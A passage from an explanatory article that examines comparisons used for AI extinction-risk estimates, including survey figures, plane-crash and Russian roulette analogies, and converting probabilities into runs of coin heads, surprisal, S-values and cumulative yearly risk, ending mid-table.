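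Only 162 people answered that question, according to *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, a Techdirt article in which Nirit Weiss-Blatt went through the survey's raw data. She cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who counted 81 people, exactly half, who gave 10% or more.

Weiss-Blatt goes too far in calling the claim false. AI Impacts randomly chose who would see the question, and a random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points if the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Harris and Raskin's bigger mistake was to pick the question with the highest median. Another 149 people estimated the chance of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median was 5%. Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome, so the broader question should have produced the higher number. AI Impacts suggests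 that the reversal came from either noise or a known bias that makes a more specific story seem more likely.

A larger group of respondents assigned probabilities, totaling 100%, to five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task. 48% of the respondents gave at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 25% gave it zero. Holt's wording on NBC, "nearly half" and "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction", fits this result well. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports similar results from the larger 2023 survey, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction.

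Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led both surveys, answers that the invitations did not mention risk and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% was for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it was only a small part. This matters for the plane comparison because a crash has no equivalent of people surviving but permanently losing control of their future. Harris dropped this distinction when he promoted the talk online with a picture of a crashed airliner and the words "10% chance EVERYONE DIES".

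The respondents had published research on machine learning, but most had no part in building the systems that worried them, so "the engineers who make the plane" doesn't quite describe them. A fair comparison would also mention the other half of the respondents, including the quarter who saw no danger at all.

### How often planes crash

Airlines had eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). From 2021 to 2025, they averaged one per 5.6 million flights. Some people survive fatal accidents, so IATA also calculates a fatality risk, which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. This risk averaged 0.12 per million flights, or about 1 in 8 million. MIT News reports that Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated a lower risk for 2018–2022, one death per 13.4 million boardings.

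A 10% chance of dying is therefore more than 800,000 times the risk of an ordinary flight. If every flight carried that chance, more than 10,000 planes would crash every day. A passenger who took one real flight a day would need about 2,400 years to reach a 10% chance of being killed.

The gap is this large partly because Hubinger's 10% covers a decade, while an average flight lasts about 2.4 hours, calculated from totals in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Someone who flew continuously for ten years, changing planes every 2.4 hours, would take about 37,000 flights and face a 0.4% chance of death. Per hour, then, a 10% risk over a decade is more than twenty times the risk of flying, rather than 800,000 times. The 800,000 figure is the right one for a single decision that exposes people to the whole 10%, but the hourly figure better describes what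 living through the decade would be like.

### Consent and refusal

Airline passengers choose to fly, and Russian roulette players choose to risk their own lives, but most people have never agreed to an extinction risk from AI. In February 2026, Russell complained that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Harris made the same point in *We Need To Start Protesting!*, an episode of the podcast The Diary Of CEO, objecting to six people making the decision "on behalf of eight billion people". Ramanathan's plane comparison reflects this lack of consent better than the later versions, because the grandchildren on his plane didn't choose to be there.

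People also can't opt out of the risk from AI the way a passenger can refuse to board a plane. An AI extinction would kill even those who have never used a chatbot. Both differences make the real case worse than the comparison.

Refusal also works differently. A passenger who won't board saves their own life, even if the plane leaves without them, and a roulette player can end the game by putting down the gun. An AI company that stops work may not save its own people or end the race. Harris and Raskin said in their talk that no single player can stop the race, and on NBC Harris agreed that asking one company to pause was unrealistic. He wanted an agreement among all of them, like the treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. According to Market Realist, Russell says that the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm" but that investors would fire any who did it alone.

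So "I wouldn't get on that plane" doesn't translate directly into advice for one researcher or one company. It is a better argument for a joint decision. The closest equivalent in aviation is a regulator grounding every aircraft of a dangerous type.

### One planeload or everyone

After Air India flight 171 crashed in June 2025, killing 241 people on board, investigators could still examine the wreckage. Aviation became safe largely through such investigations. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents involving commercial jets since 1959, only 31 of them in the last ten years, and the fatal accident rate fell by 60% from one decade to the next. Nobody could investigate an extinction, so the plane comparison understates the real case here too.

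### The benefit of the trip

The comparisons are least fair in how they treat benefits. A roulette player wins a bet at most, and a passenger can usually take another flight. Bostrom names Russell among the writers who liken AI to Russian roulette and argues that his own comparison, risky surgery, is better. On that view, passengers who refuse to board aren't safe either, because they will eventually die of something else.

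The plane comparison overlooks cases where people reasonably accept a large risk. Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor", but people with fatal illnesses do accept very dangerous drugs.

Surgery is also an imperfect comparison. The patient consents, the surgeon usually has a record of earlier operations, and a failure kills one person. Humanity is not dying, since new people are born as others die, so the comparison works only if we count just the people alive now, as Bostrom does. He warns in his preface that other important factors would affect the best timing.

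The surgery comparison barely applies to much of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate, which includes risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Nuclear war offers no prospect of benefits such as cures for disease, so Russian roulette remains a reasonable comparison for risks of that kind.

### Counted chances and guesses

The odds in Russian roulette follow from the number of chambers in the revolver, and the odds of a plane crash can be estimated from IATA's crash counts. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI to count. Even in aviation, the figures for a new model are less certain than they look. The Bristol researcher John Downer argues that the calculations regulators use to predict a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle, although they do work in practice. He attributes their success to ways of managing reliability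 that are specific to aviation, and doubts that nuclear engineers can use them. New airliners resemble older ones that have made millions of flights, but superintelligence would have no such predecessor.

This difference means the true chance may be far below 10% or far above it. But a passenger wouldn't be reassured to learn that the engineers had guessed the 10%, or that their guesses ranged from zero to more than half, and most people would want someone to test the plane first.

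Russell's untested plane is therefore easier to defend than the 10% version, because it doesn't depend on a survey and it puts the burden of showing that the technology is safe on the people who want to launch it. The numerical comparisons do rebut the common reply that 5% or 10% is too small to worry about, but they can't show that the estimate is right or that no benefit could justify the risk. Someone who accepts the estimate and still wants to go ahead has to argue that the benefits justify the risk and explain who agreed to take it.

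## How many heads in a row match a given chance?

A 5% chance is slightly less likely than four heads in a row from a fair coin, and a 10% chance is slightly less likely than three. A run of heads can be made longer or shorter to match a given chance, unlike Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. *The Norm Chronicles*, by Michael Blastland and David Spiegelhalter, combines the two in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How big is your chance of dying in an ordinary day?* (2013). In their imaginary Russian roulette, someone throws 20 coins in the air, and the player dies only if all of them land heads.

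The chance of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, close to the average daily risk of a violent or accidental death in Britain. Understanding Uncertainty's *The numbers in "Tails you win"* bases this risk on 17,201 such deaths among 55 million people in England and Wales in 2010. That is 313 deaths per million people a year, or nearly one per million a day.

### The conversion

A fair coin lands heads half the time, so two heads in a row have a chance of ½ × ½ = ¼, and each further head halves the chance again. A run of *s* heads has the probability

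*p* = 1/2<sup>*s*</sup>.

To go the other way, take the chance as 1 in *N* and count how many times you have to double 1 to reach *N*. For a 5% chance, *N* is 20, and the doublings go 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Since 20 lies between 16 and 32, the answer is between four and five heads. A logarithm gives the exact figure:

*s* = −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) = log<sub>2</sub>(*N*).

The heads-in-a-row equivalent of a 1-in-*N* chance is log *N* divided by log 2, which works on a calculator without base-2 logarithms. For 5%, or 1 in 20, this is 1.301 ÷ 0.301 = 4.32. The decimal shows where the chance falls between four and five heads in a row.

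| Chance | Heads-in-a-row equivalent | Nearest whole run | Chance of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 | 2 | 25% |
| 1 in 6 | 2.6 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 5% | 4.3 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 7 | 0.78% |
| 0.12% | 9.7 | 10 | 0.098% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 | 1 in 8,192 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1 in 50 million | 25.6 | 26 | 1 in 67 million |

Ten heads in a row have a chance of 1 in 1,024, so a chance a thousand times smaller needs about ten more heads. A chance of one in a billion is therefore about the same as 30 heads in a row.

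Rounding to a whole flip changes the number of heads by at most half, which can misstate the chance by a factor of up to √2, or about 1.4. Toby Ord's 1 in 6 and a 10% estimate both round to three heads, although the first is two-thirds larger. Marcus Williams's 70% is close to the worst case, because it is equivalent to 0.51 heads, which rounds to one head, or 50%. Coins are a poor way to express any probability above 50%, because the chance of getting heads on even one flip is lower than that.

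An error of this size matters little when the original number was a gut feeling. A more careful writer can describe 5% as "slightly less likely than four heads".

### Equal steps

One more head always halves the chance, whether from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%, though this can be hard to see in percentages. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1 in 63 chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. An impact could have caused serious damage but not extinction. Gizmodo's *An Asteroid Has a 1-in-63 Chance of Hitting Earth in 2032* reported that the Harvard statistician Lucas Janson compared the risk to getting six heads in a row. The two chances are nearly equal, at 1.58% for the asteroid and 1.56% for six heads.

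The estimate then rose to 3.1%, the highest NASA had recorded for such an asteroid, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat*. Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* gives the later figures.

| Date in February 2025 | Chance of impact | Heads-in-a-row equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3.1% | 5.0 |
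| 19 | 1.5% | 6.1 |
| 24 | 0.004% | 14.6 |

The two falls were about the same size in percentage points, 1.6 and 1.5, but the first only halved the risk, while the second divided it by 375. The first fall is equivalent to adding one more head to the run, and the second to adding more than eight.

### Surprisal

In information theory, the mathematical study of messages, this quantity is called surprisal. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of zero, because nobody learns anything from hearing that it happened. The less likely the event, the higher its surprisal. Surprisal is measured in bits, and a single head has a surprisal of one bit.

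P. Fraundorf of the University of Missouri–St. Louis proposes that news media report surprisal instead of saying "there's a small chance". UMSL's *Examples of Surprisal* illustrates how this could help someone decide whether to be vaccinated against smallpox. Suppose your chance of catching the disease is 16 bits (1 in 65,536), and the chance that it kills you if you catch it is 2 bits (1 in 4). Multiplying the probabilities means adding the bits, so your chance of dying from smallpox is 18 bits. The vaccine's chance of harming you is about 20 bits, or two more heads in a row, so it is about four times less likely to harm you than smallpox is to kill you.

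Adding bits gives the chance that both events happen, provided they are independent or, as with smallpox, the second figure is the chance given the first event. It doesn't give the chance that at least one happens. Someone facing two independent 5% risks has a 0.25% chance of suffering both (8.6 heads) but a 9.75% chance of suffering at least one (3.4 heads).

Fraundorf's list includes a mass extinction caused by a gamma-ray burst, a violent explosion in space. The chance of this happening today is below 1 in 365 billion, or more than 38 bits. At the same rate, the limit over a century would be about 23 bits, so a number of heads should be given with the period it covers.

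*Metric-first & entropy-first surprises* (2011) repeats the proposal and points out that anyone with a few coins can check what a surprisal means. A reader can get a feel for 5% by throwing four coins together until they all land heads, which happens once in 16 throws on average. For one in a million, Fraundorf suggests imagining hundreds of thousands of throws of twenty coins without once seeing all heads.

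### S-values

Some statisticians use runs of heads to explain the results of experiments. Researchers often report a p-value, which is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if the hypothesis they are testing, and every other assumption in the analysis, were correct. In *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, Rafi and Greenland (2020) convert the p-value into an S-value, using the formula above.

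They ask the reader to imagine betting on tails and testing the coin first. One head in one toss is hardly evidence of a bias towards heads, but ten in ten would be. An S-value expresses the evidence against any hypothesis as a number of heads in a row. Many fields treat a p-value of 0.05 as the threshold for a "statistically significant" result, which corresponds to an S-value of 4.3, or about four heads in a row. Rafi and Greenland consider this weak evidence. If half of patients recover without treatment, four recoveries in four treated patients would rarely justify recommending a new drug. Particle physicists require the equivalent of nearly 22 heads in a row before they announce a discovery.

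Rafi and Greenland apply the method to a study of antidepressants in pregnancy and autism. One analysis found a 61% higher rate of autism among exposed children, but the p-value for no association was 0.0505, just above the 0.05 threshold, so the researchers reported no association. The S-value was 4.3 heads against no association and only 1.4 against a doubling of the rate. The data therefore fitted a doubling better than the reported conclusion, although neither S-value shows what caused the higher rate.

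Some everyday statistical software now prints S-values next to p-values. *S Values*, from marginaleffects, describes one such program and gives an example in which a p-value of 0.00186 corresponds to nine heads in a row. Rafi and Greenland got encouraging informal results with such devices in the classroom, but called for formal experiments to test whether they help.

The same number of heads means different things for a p-value and for an extinction estimate. A p-value is calculated by assuming that the hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true. A 5% extinction estimate, however, estimates the probability of extinction itself.

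The number of heads also doesn't show whether a chance is large enough to matter. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) describes the coin as a benchmark, not a universal scale of high and low surprise, and argues that the risk people accept depends on the situation. So 4.3 heads can be weak evidence that a drug works but an alarming chance of extinction.

### Scales based on ten

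In *The Improbability Scale* (2005), the Fermilab researcher David Ritchie scores an event of probability *p* as −log<sub>10</sub>(*p*), which counts factors of ten instead of factors of two. An event that is certain scores 0, a 10% chance scores 1 and a 1% chance scores 2. Multiplying a score by 3.32 gives the equivalent number of heads in a row. The table compares a 5% chance of extinction with some of Ritchie's examples.

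| Event | Improbability Scale | Heads-in-a-row equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling a total of 7 with two dice | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Human extinction, if its chance is 5% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Major failure on the next space shuttle launch | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Your birthday being tomorrow | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| Being struck by lightning in a given year | 5.4 | 18.1 |
| Being dealt a royal flush in five cards | 5.8 | 19.3 |
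| Winning the Powerball jackpot | 8.1 | about 27 |
| A supernova close enough to harm life on Earth, in a given year | 8.8 | about 29 |

The shuttle figure comes from a speech in 2000 by NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, who wanted to reduce the chance of a major failure from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000 and eventually to 1 in a million. Ritchie thought the public would understand the 1 in 200 risk better as a score of 2.3, because they could compare it with 2.6, the score for the chance that tomorrow is your birthday. To score the chance of independent events all happening, you add their scores, just as you add numbers of heads in a row. Being struck by lightning on your birthday scores 5.4 + 2.6 = 8.0, about the same as winning Powerball.

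Ritchie's scores are easy to work out for round numbers such as 1 in 10,000, which has four zeros and scores 4. Without decimals, the scale is too coarse for most extinction estimates. Rounding to a whole number can misstate a chance by a factor of up to 3.2, and 5% and 10% would both score 1. The scale also doesn't use coin flips, which let people test a chance for themselves.

In *Nines of safety* (2021), the mathematician Terence Tao proposed the same scale for the chance of avoiding a disaster. He counts the nines in that chance, so 90% is one nine of safety and 99% is two. Russian roulette has 0.8 nines, and a 5% extinction risk gives humanity 1.3 nines. Tao notes that most people would refuse to board an aircraft with three nines, which would crash on 0.1% of its flights.

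*Risk language and dialects* (Royston, 1997) describes an earlier scale that runs from 0 to 10, with 10 for certainty and 4 for one in a million. It warns that the scale makes very different chances easy to list together but may not convey how different they are. This applies to all logarithmic scales, including heads in a row. A 5% chance is 2.5 million times as large as 1 in 50 million, the upper limit Dar and colleagues calculated for the RHIC collider. In heads, the two are 4.3 and 25.6, so a reader could easily think the second chance is only about six times smaller.

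Royston's remedy is to describe the smaller chances as distances. A 1 in 100 chance is like picking the one marked stick from a 100-metre line of metre-long sticks. For one in a million, the line would stretch from London to John O'Groats, at the far end of Scotland.

### A run somewhere in a longer sequence

The conversion works only for a run in a fixed place, such as five heads in the next five flips, which has a chance of 3.1%. The chance of at least five heads in a row somewhere in 100 flips is much higher, 81% according to the *Streak Calculator*, because the run can start at many points.

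A run of heads is more likely to appear somewhere in a longer sequence of flips. The chance of two heads in two flips is 1 in 4. Three flips can land in eight ways, three of which (HHH, HHT and THH) contain two heads in a row, so the chance rises to 3 in 8. For longer sequences, one can calculate the chance by tracking the current run and the number of flips left, as in a note from TU Eindhoven. Each flip is equally likely to lengthen the run by one or reset it to zero. Repeating this calculation gives a 25% chance of five heads in a row somewhere in 20 flips.

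Even experts can get this wrong when they estimate quickly. The hosts of the radio programme Radiolab flipped a coin 100 times and got seven tails in a row. Jonathan Koehler, a professor they consulted, estimated the chance of a run of seven heads or seven tails at about 1 in 6 (*Stochasticity*, 2009). He treated the 100 flips as 14 blocks of seven, each with a 1 in 64 chance. He knew the answer would be too low, because it missed runs that start in one block and end in the next. A simulation put the chance at 54%.

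Koehler used 1 in 64 rather than 1 in 128 because he was counting runs of either heads or tails. The chance also doubles in any other comparison that doesn't name the side. For example, the chance that five coins all land the same way is 6.25%, twice the chance of five heads.

The illusionist Derren Brown exploited the fact that a run of heads is more likely somewhere in a long series of flips than in a fixed set of flips. He appeared on television flipping ten heads in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance in any given ten flips. NRICH's *The Derren Brown Coin Flipping Scam* explains that he had filmed himself for about ten hours until it happened, then showed only the last ten flips.

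When people compare an extinction estimate with a run of heads, they mean a single attempt at the run, covering the estimate's whole period. For example, someone who compares a 5% chance with four heads in a row means flipping a coin only four times and getting heads every time.

### The wait for a run

On average, it takes 62 flips to get five heads in a row. That's Maths' *Twenty Heads in Succession* (2016) derives this one head at a time. Let *w*<sub>*n*</sub> be the average number of flips needed for *n* heads in a row. You first need *n* − 1 heads, then one more flip. Half the time that flip is a tail and you have to start again, so

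*w*<sub>*n*</sub> = *w*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + 1 + ½*w*<sub>*n*</sub>, which gives *w*<sub>*n*</sub> = 2(*w*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + 1).

Starting with no heads, it takes an average of 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62 flips to get one, two, three, four and five heads in a row. The average for *n* heads in a row is 2(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) flips, which is 2,046 for ten heads and 2,097,150 for twenty.

Getting five heads in a row takes 62 flips on average. The chance of five heads is 1 in 32, so it takes an average of 32 attempts, not 32 flips. Most attempts end in a tail after one or two flips, and the average attempt lasts 1.94 flips.

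### The next flip

After four heads, the chance that the fifth flip is also heads is still 50%. The 3.1% chance of five heads in a row applies only before the first flip. Past failures don't make a run more likely either. In an example from NRICH, someone who has made 5,000 flips without getting ten heads in a row, and has just got a tail, should still expect to need another 2,046 flips.

All this assumes that the coin is fair, and a long enough run of heads is a reason to doubt that it is. That's Maths concludes that after 20 heads the coin is more likely than not unbalanced. That depends on how common unbalanced coins are. If one coin in a million had two heads and the rest were fair, a coin that landed heads 20 times in a row would have about a 50% chance of being two-headed.

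## How do people judge a run of heads?

A run of heads conveys a small chance only if people know roughly how rare the run is. Psychologists have found that people tend to think an all-heads sequence is less likely than a mixed one of the same length, which makes five heads in a row seem rarer than it is (the true chance is 3.1%). They have also found that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, which makes the run seem more common. Listeners will think the extinction risk is smaller than the speaker meant if the run seems too rare, and larger if it seems too common.

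### Sequences that look random

Any exact sequence of five coin flips has a chance of 1 in 32. Five heads in a row is as likely as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, but it looks rarer. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) showed the same effect with births in *Subjective Probability*. They told Israeli high-school students that 72 of a city's families with six children had girls and boys in the order GBGBBG, then asked how many had the order BGBBBB. The two orders are about equally likely, so the answer should be about 72. Of the 92 students, 75 thought the second order was less likely, and the median estimate was 30 families.

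Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge how likely a sequence is by how well it represents the process behind it, a rule of thumb they called representativeness. Since a fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run, people expect roughly equal numbers of heads and tails even in a short sequence. They also expect the sequence to look irregular. The students thought BBBGGG was less likely than GBBGBG, although both contain three boys and three girls. A run of heads seems unlikely to people because it has no tails and no irregularity.

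A radio experiment in the 1930s showed the same preference on a much larger scale. A panel tried to transmit five binary symbols by telepathy to listeners, who sent in over a million guesses. Listeners did much better than chance on some sequences and much worse on others, depending largely on how random the sequence looked. Their preference for guessing random-looking sequences, rather than telepathy, made them right more often when the panel had chosen one.

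These results show only how people compare sequences. The typical student thought BGBBBB was less than half as likely as GBGBBG, but the students didn't estimate the probability of either. Someone could correctly give five heads a 3% chance but wrongly give HTTHT 10%.

### The gambler's fallacy

The same expectation of balance leads to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, write that people see chance as self-correcting, so black seems due after a long run of red at roulette. In fact, later flips only dilute an early imbalance. If a coin lands heads five times and the next 1,000 flips split evenly, there are still five more heads than tails, but the share of heads has fallen from 100% to 50.2%.

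The gambler's fallacy makes a run of heads seem rarer than it is, by a larger factor with each flip. Suppose someone believes the chance of heads is 50% on the first flip but falls to 45%, 40%, 35% and 30% on the next four. Multiplying these gives five heads in a row a 0.9% chance, less than a third of the true 3.1%.

People often make the opposite mistake when they think a person controls the outcome. They expect a basketball player who has scored several times in a row to score again, a belief known as the hot hand. Rao and Hastie, in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, compared people's predictions for a random mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal and a financial market. They propose that the predictions depend on what people think produces the sequence. Most people think of a coin as random, so coin flips are more likely to lead them to the gambler's fallacy than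 to a belief in the hot hand.

### Several things all happening

A run of heads is also a joint event, which happens only if several separate events all happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a combination of events. Tversky and Kahneman describe three of the bets, in which players drew marbles from a bag and put each one back before drawing again.

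| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| One red marble, from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Seven red marbles in a row, from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| At least one red marble in seven draws, from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

In both comparisons, most people chose the worse bet. They preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and they preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven draws.

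Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, studied how people judge the chance of making the right choice at every one of several stages, as on a journey with several changes of transport. Their participants also overestimated this chance.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to anchoring, in which people start from one number and don't move far enough away from it. In the marble bets, people started from the 90% chance of a single red and didn't lower it enough for seven in a row. The same thing can happen when people start a calculation and guess the rest. One group of high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group had the same numbers in ascending order. The median answer was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students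 probably multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise the result enough.

Each extra flip halves the chance of getting all heads, so someone who stopped calculating early would give too high an answer. For example, someone might correctly work out that three heads have a 1 in 8 chance, then lower this only a little for two more flips and give five heads a 10% chance. That is more than three times the true chance of 1 in 32, and the error would probably grow with longer runs.

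The marble bets don't show how large the error is for coins. Someone who prefers a 48% chance to a 50% chance may be only slightly wrong about either. Coin flips also start from 50% instead of 90%, so people have a lower number to anchor on.

### Hahn and Warren's defence

The feeling that runs are rare may have some basis in experience. Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, point out that people see only short stretches of random events and can keep only the last few in mind. In a short stretch of coin flips, HHHH is less likely than HHHT to appear at least once.

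On average, HHHH takes longer to appear than HHHT, even though each has a 1 in 16 chance in any particular four flips. Both begin with three heads in a row, which take 14 flips on average. If you are waiting for HHHT and the next flip is heads, the last three flips are still heads, so you still only need a tail. The first tail comes an average of two flips after the first three heads, for a total of 16. If you are waiting for HHHH and the next flip is tails, you have to start again, which raises the average to 30.

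HHHH takes longer on average to appear for the first time, but its appearances tend to cluster. After one HHHH, the next flip has a 50% chance of completing another, because the last three heads count toward it. Two appearances of HHHT can't overlap. Each sequence appears 1.06 times on average in 20 flips, but because HHHH clusters, it is missing from more than half of such series, while HHHT is missing from only a quarter.

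Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception*, tested the idea on 12 students. Each student watched 600 random ones and zeros in blocks of 20, then tried to produce 600 similar digits. On average, the students produced too few runs. A run such as 0000 should appear 1.06 times per block, but such runs appeared only about 0.7 times. However, the share of blocks that contained each four-digit pattern at least once closely followed the share in truly random blocks, with a correlation of 0.97. The shortfall came mostly from a lack of blocks with many overlapping runs, which are rare even in truly random digits. The sample was small, but the result fits the theory that people learn which patterns tend to turn up at all.

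Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley (2018), in *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences*, found much less support for it in three larger experiments:

- 149 people estimated the chance that a sequence of four, five or six flips would appear at least once in a longer series.
- 151 people chose between pairs of five-flip sequences and won a cent each time their choice appeared in 20 simulated flips.
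- 3,123 people each made one choice between two five-flip sequences and won a small bonus if theirs came up first.

In the first experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to all-heads and all-tails sequences, as Hahn and Warren would predict. Most of the other ratings didn't follow the real chances. People rated HHHT below HHTH, which is less likely to appear, and far below HHTT, which is equally likely. The average ratings depended almost entirely on how a sequence looked, mainly on how evenly it was split between heads and tails and how often it switched between them. In the third experiment, people picked the winner 51.5% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing.

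People seem to judge sequences mostly by how they look, which happens to give the right answer for all heads in a longer series. In *Why three heads are a better bet than four* (2010), a reply to critics, Hahn and Warren describe the gambler's fallacy as a less serious error than it seems, but they don't fully defend people's intuitions.

Their argument also doesn't apply directly to the comparison with extinction, because that comparison involves a fixed number of flips. In exactly four flips, HHHH and HHHT are equally likely, and someone who thinks otherwise is wrong.

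### Estimates for runs of different lengths

The most useful experiment would ask people to estimate the chance of two heads in two flips, three in three, and so on up to ten or twenty. Few studies seem to have done anything close to this. Reimers and colleagues knew of no systematic study before their own of how likely people think different sequences are. Their experiment used longer series of flips for longer sequences, so the true chance of an all-heads run fell much more slowly with length than it does in a fixed number of flips.

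| Run | Length of series | Chance of the run somewhere in the series | Chance in exactly that many flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 20 flips | 48% | 6.25% |
| 5 heads | 30 flips | 37% | 3.1% |
| 6 heads | 40 flips | 26% | 1.6% |

The ratings therefore can't show whether people understand that each extra head halves the chance.

Kahneman and Tversky came closer in another part of their 1972 study. They asked students to estimate, for a region with about ten births a day, the percentage of days with no boys, one boy, and so on up to ten. Ten boys in ten births is about as likely as ten heads in ten flips, or 0.1%. The students spread their estimates too widely, about as widely as would be correct for five births a day. This suggests they overestimated the chance of very uneven results, though the format may be partly responsible, because anyone answering in whole percentages had to give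 ten boys either zero or at least 1%, which is ten times too high.

Other groups of students answered the same question for 100 or 1,000 births a day. Their estimates were practically the same, although a day with 1,000 births is far less likely than a day with ten to have more than 60% boys. If people pay so little attention to the number of births, they may also miss much of the difference between five heads in a row and ten.

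However, Kahneman and Tversky's students underestimated a perfect run in another problem, where each trial had an 80% chance of success. Most of them thought ten successes in ten trials were less likely than six, but the true chances are 10.7% for ten and 8.8% for six. A sample with no failures seemed wrong to them, even though failures were uncommon.

More recent experiments suggest that the direction of the error depends on the number of flips. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid people for accurate answers about coin flips. Participants overestimated the chance that a short sequence would be balanced between heads and tails, but underestimated the chance that a large sample would be close to 50% heads. The second error was less consistent than earlier studies had suggested.

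A 5% chance is equivalent to just over four heads in a row, which is a short sequence. If people expect short sequences to be balanced, four heads will probably seem rarer to them than it is, so the extinction risk will seem smaller. This conclusion is tentative because the studies of joint events suggest the opposite error, and which error is stronger may depend on the wording. For example, someone who sees "HHHH" on a page may notice how unnatural it looks, while someone who hears "heads, then heads again, then two more" may think of four fairly likely events.

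### Surprisal and felt surprise

Surprisal depends only on an outcome's probability, so it can differ from how surprised people feel. HHHHH and HTTHT both have a surprisal of 5 bits, but only the first is likely to feel surprising. One reason may be that people think of HTTHT as a typical mixture of heads and tails instead of an exact sequence. Ten of the 32 possible sequences contain two heads and three tails, so getting that mixture in any order has a surprisal of only 1.7 bits.

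In *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, Rovetta (2026) distinguishes surprisal from the feeling of surprise and from a change in belief. In one of the paper's examples, a footballer known to be poor scores with a spectacular bicycle kick. Spectators may be astonished but put the goal down to luck and think no better of the player. Similarly, five heads in a row may startle someone who remains certain that the coin is fair. Someone less certain may also change their belief and start to suspect a trick.

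How surprising a run feels also depends on what is at stake. In an earlier paper, *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference*, Rovetta suggests that a merely curious person might suspect a biased coin after four or five heads in a row, but might wait for seven or eight if a false accusation would have serious consequences. The 2026 paper gives a similar example with money, though both examples are illustrations rather than experimental results. Suppose you win $100 if you correctly bet that a coin favours heads. If a wrong bet costs $5, three heads in three flips might persuade you to bet, but if it costs $100, you might want at least five.

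### Does the comparison help people understand?

Neither of Rovetta's papers tests whether people understand a probability better after hearing it as a run of heads, and Rafi and Greenland's encouraging classroom results were informal. A proper test would give some people a percentage and others a run of heads, then check whether they could estimate the chance and compare it with other risks. It would also measure alarm separately, since a run of heads could frighten people more without helping them understand the number.

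Most people have flipped coins and still misjudge which sequences are likely, but watching many flips may help. *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why?*, by Reimers and colleagues, describes an experiment by Farmer, Warren and Hahn in which people watched 200 random outcomes. Afterwards they were better at recognising and producing random sequences and less prone to the gambler's fallacy. People who saw the same outcomes in groups of five didn't improve. This may be a problem for Fraundorf's suggestion of throwing a few coins at a time to get a feel for a probability, although his exercise has people count how often all the coins land heads, which the experiment didn't test.

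## What does a small yearly risk add up to?

A 1% risk of disaster each year means a 63% chance of at least one disaster over a century, because avoiding disaster takes a hundred safe years in a row. People tend to underestimate such cumulative risks. In the marble bets, they underestimated the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries.

### From a year to a century

Cumulative risk is the chance that an event happens at least once over many years or exposures. The easiest way to find it is to start with the chance that the event never happens. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of one safe year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* safe years in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In every other case there is at least one disaster, so

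cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of a hundred safe years is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 36.6%, which leaves a 63.4% chance of disaster.

To turn a total risk *P* back into a yearly one, use

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Toby Ord's 1 in 6 for the next hundred years works out at 0.18% a year, or about 1 in 550.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over an 80-year life | Over a century |
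|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 7.7% | 9.5% |
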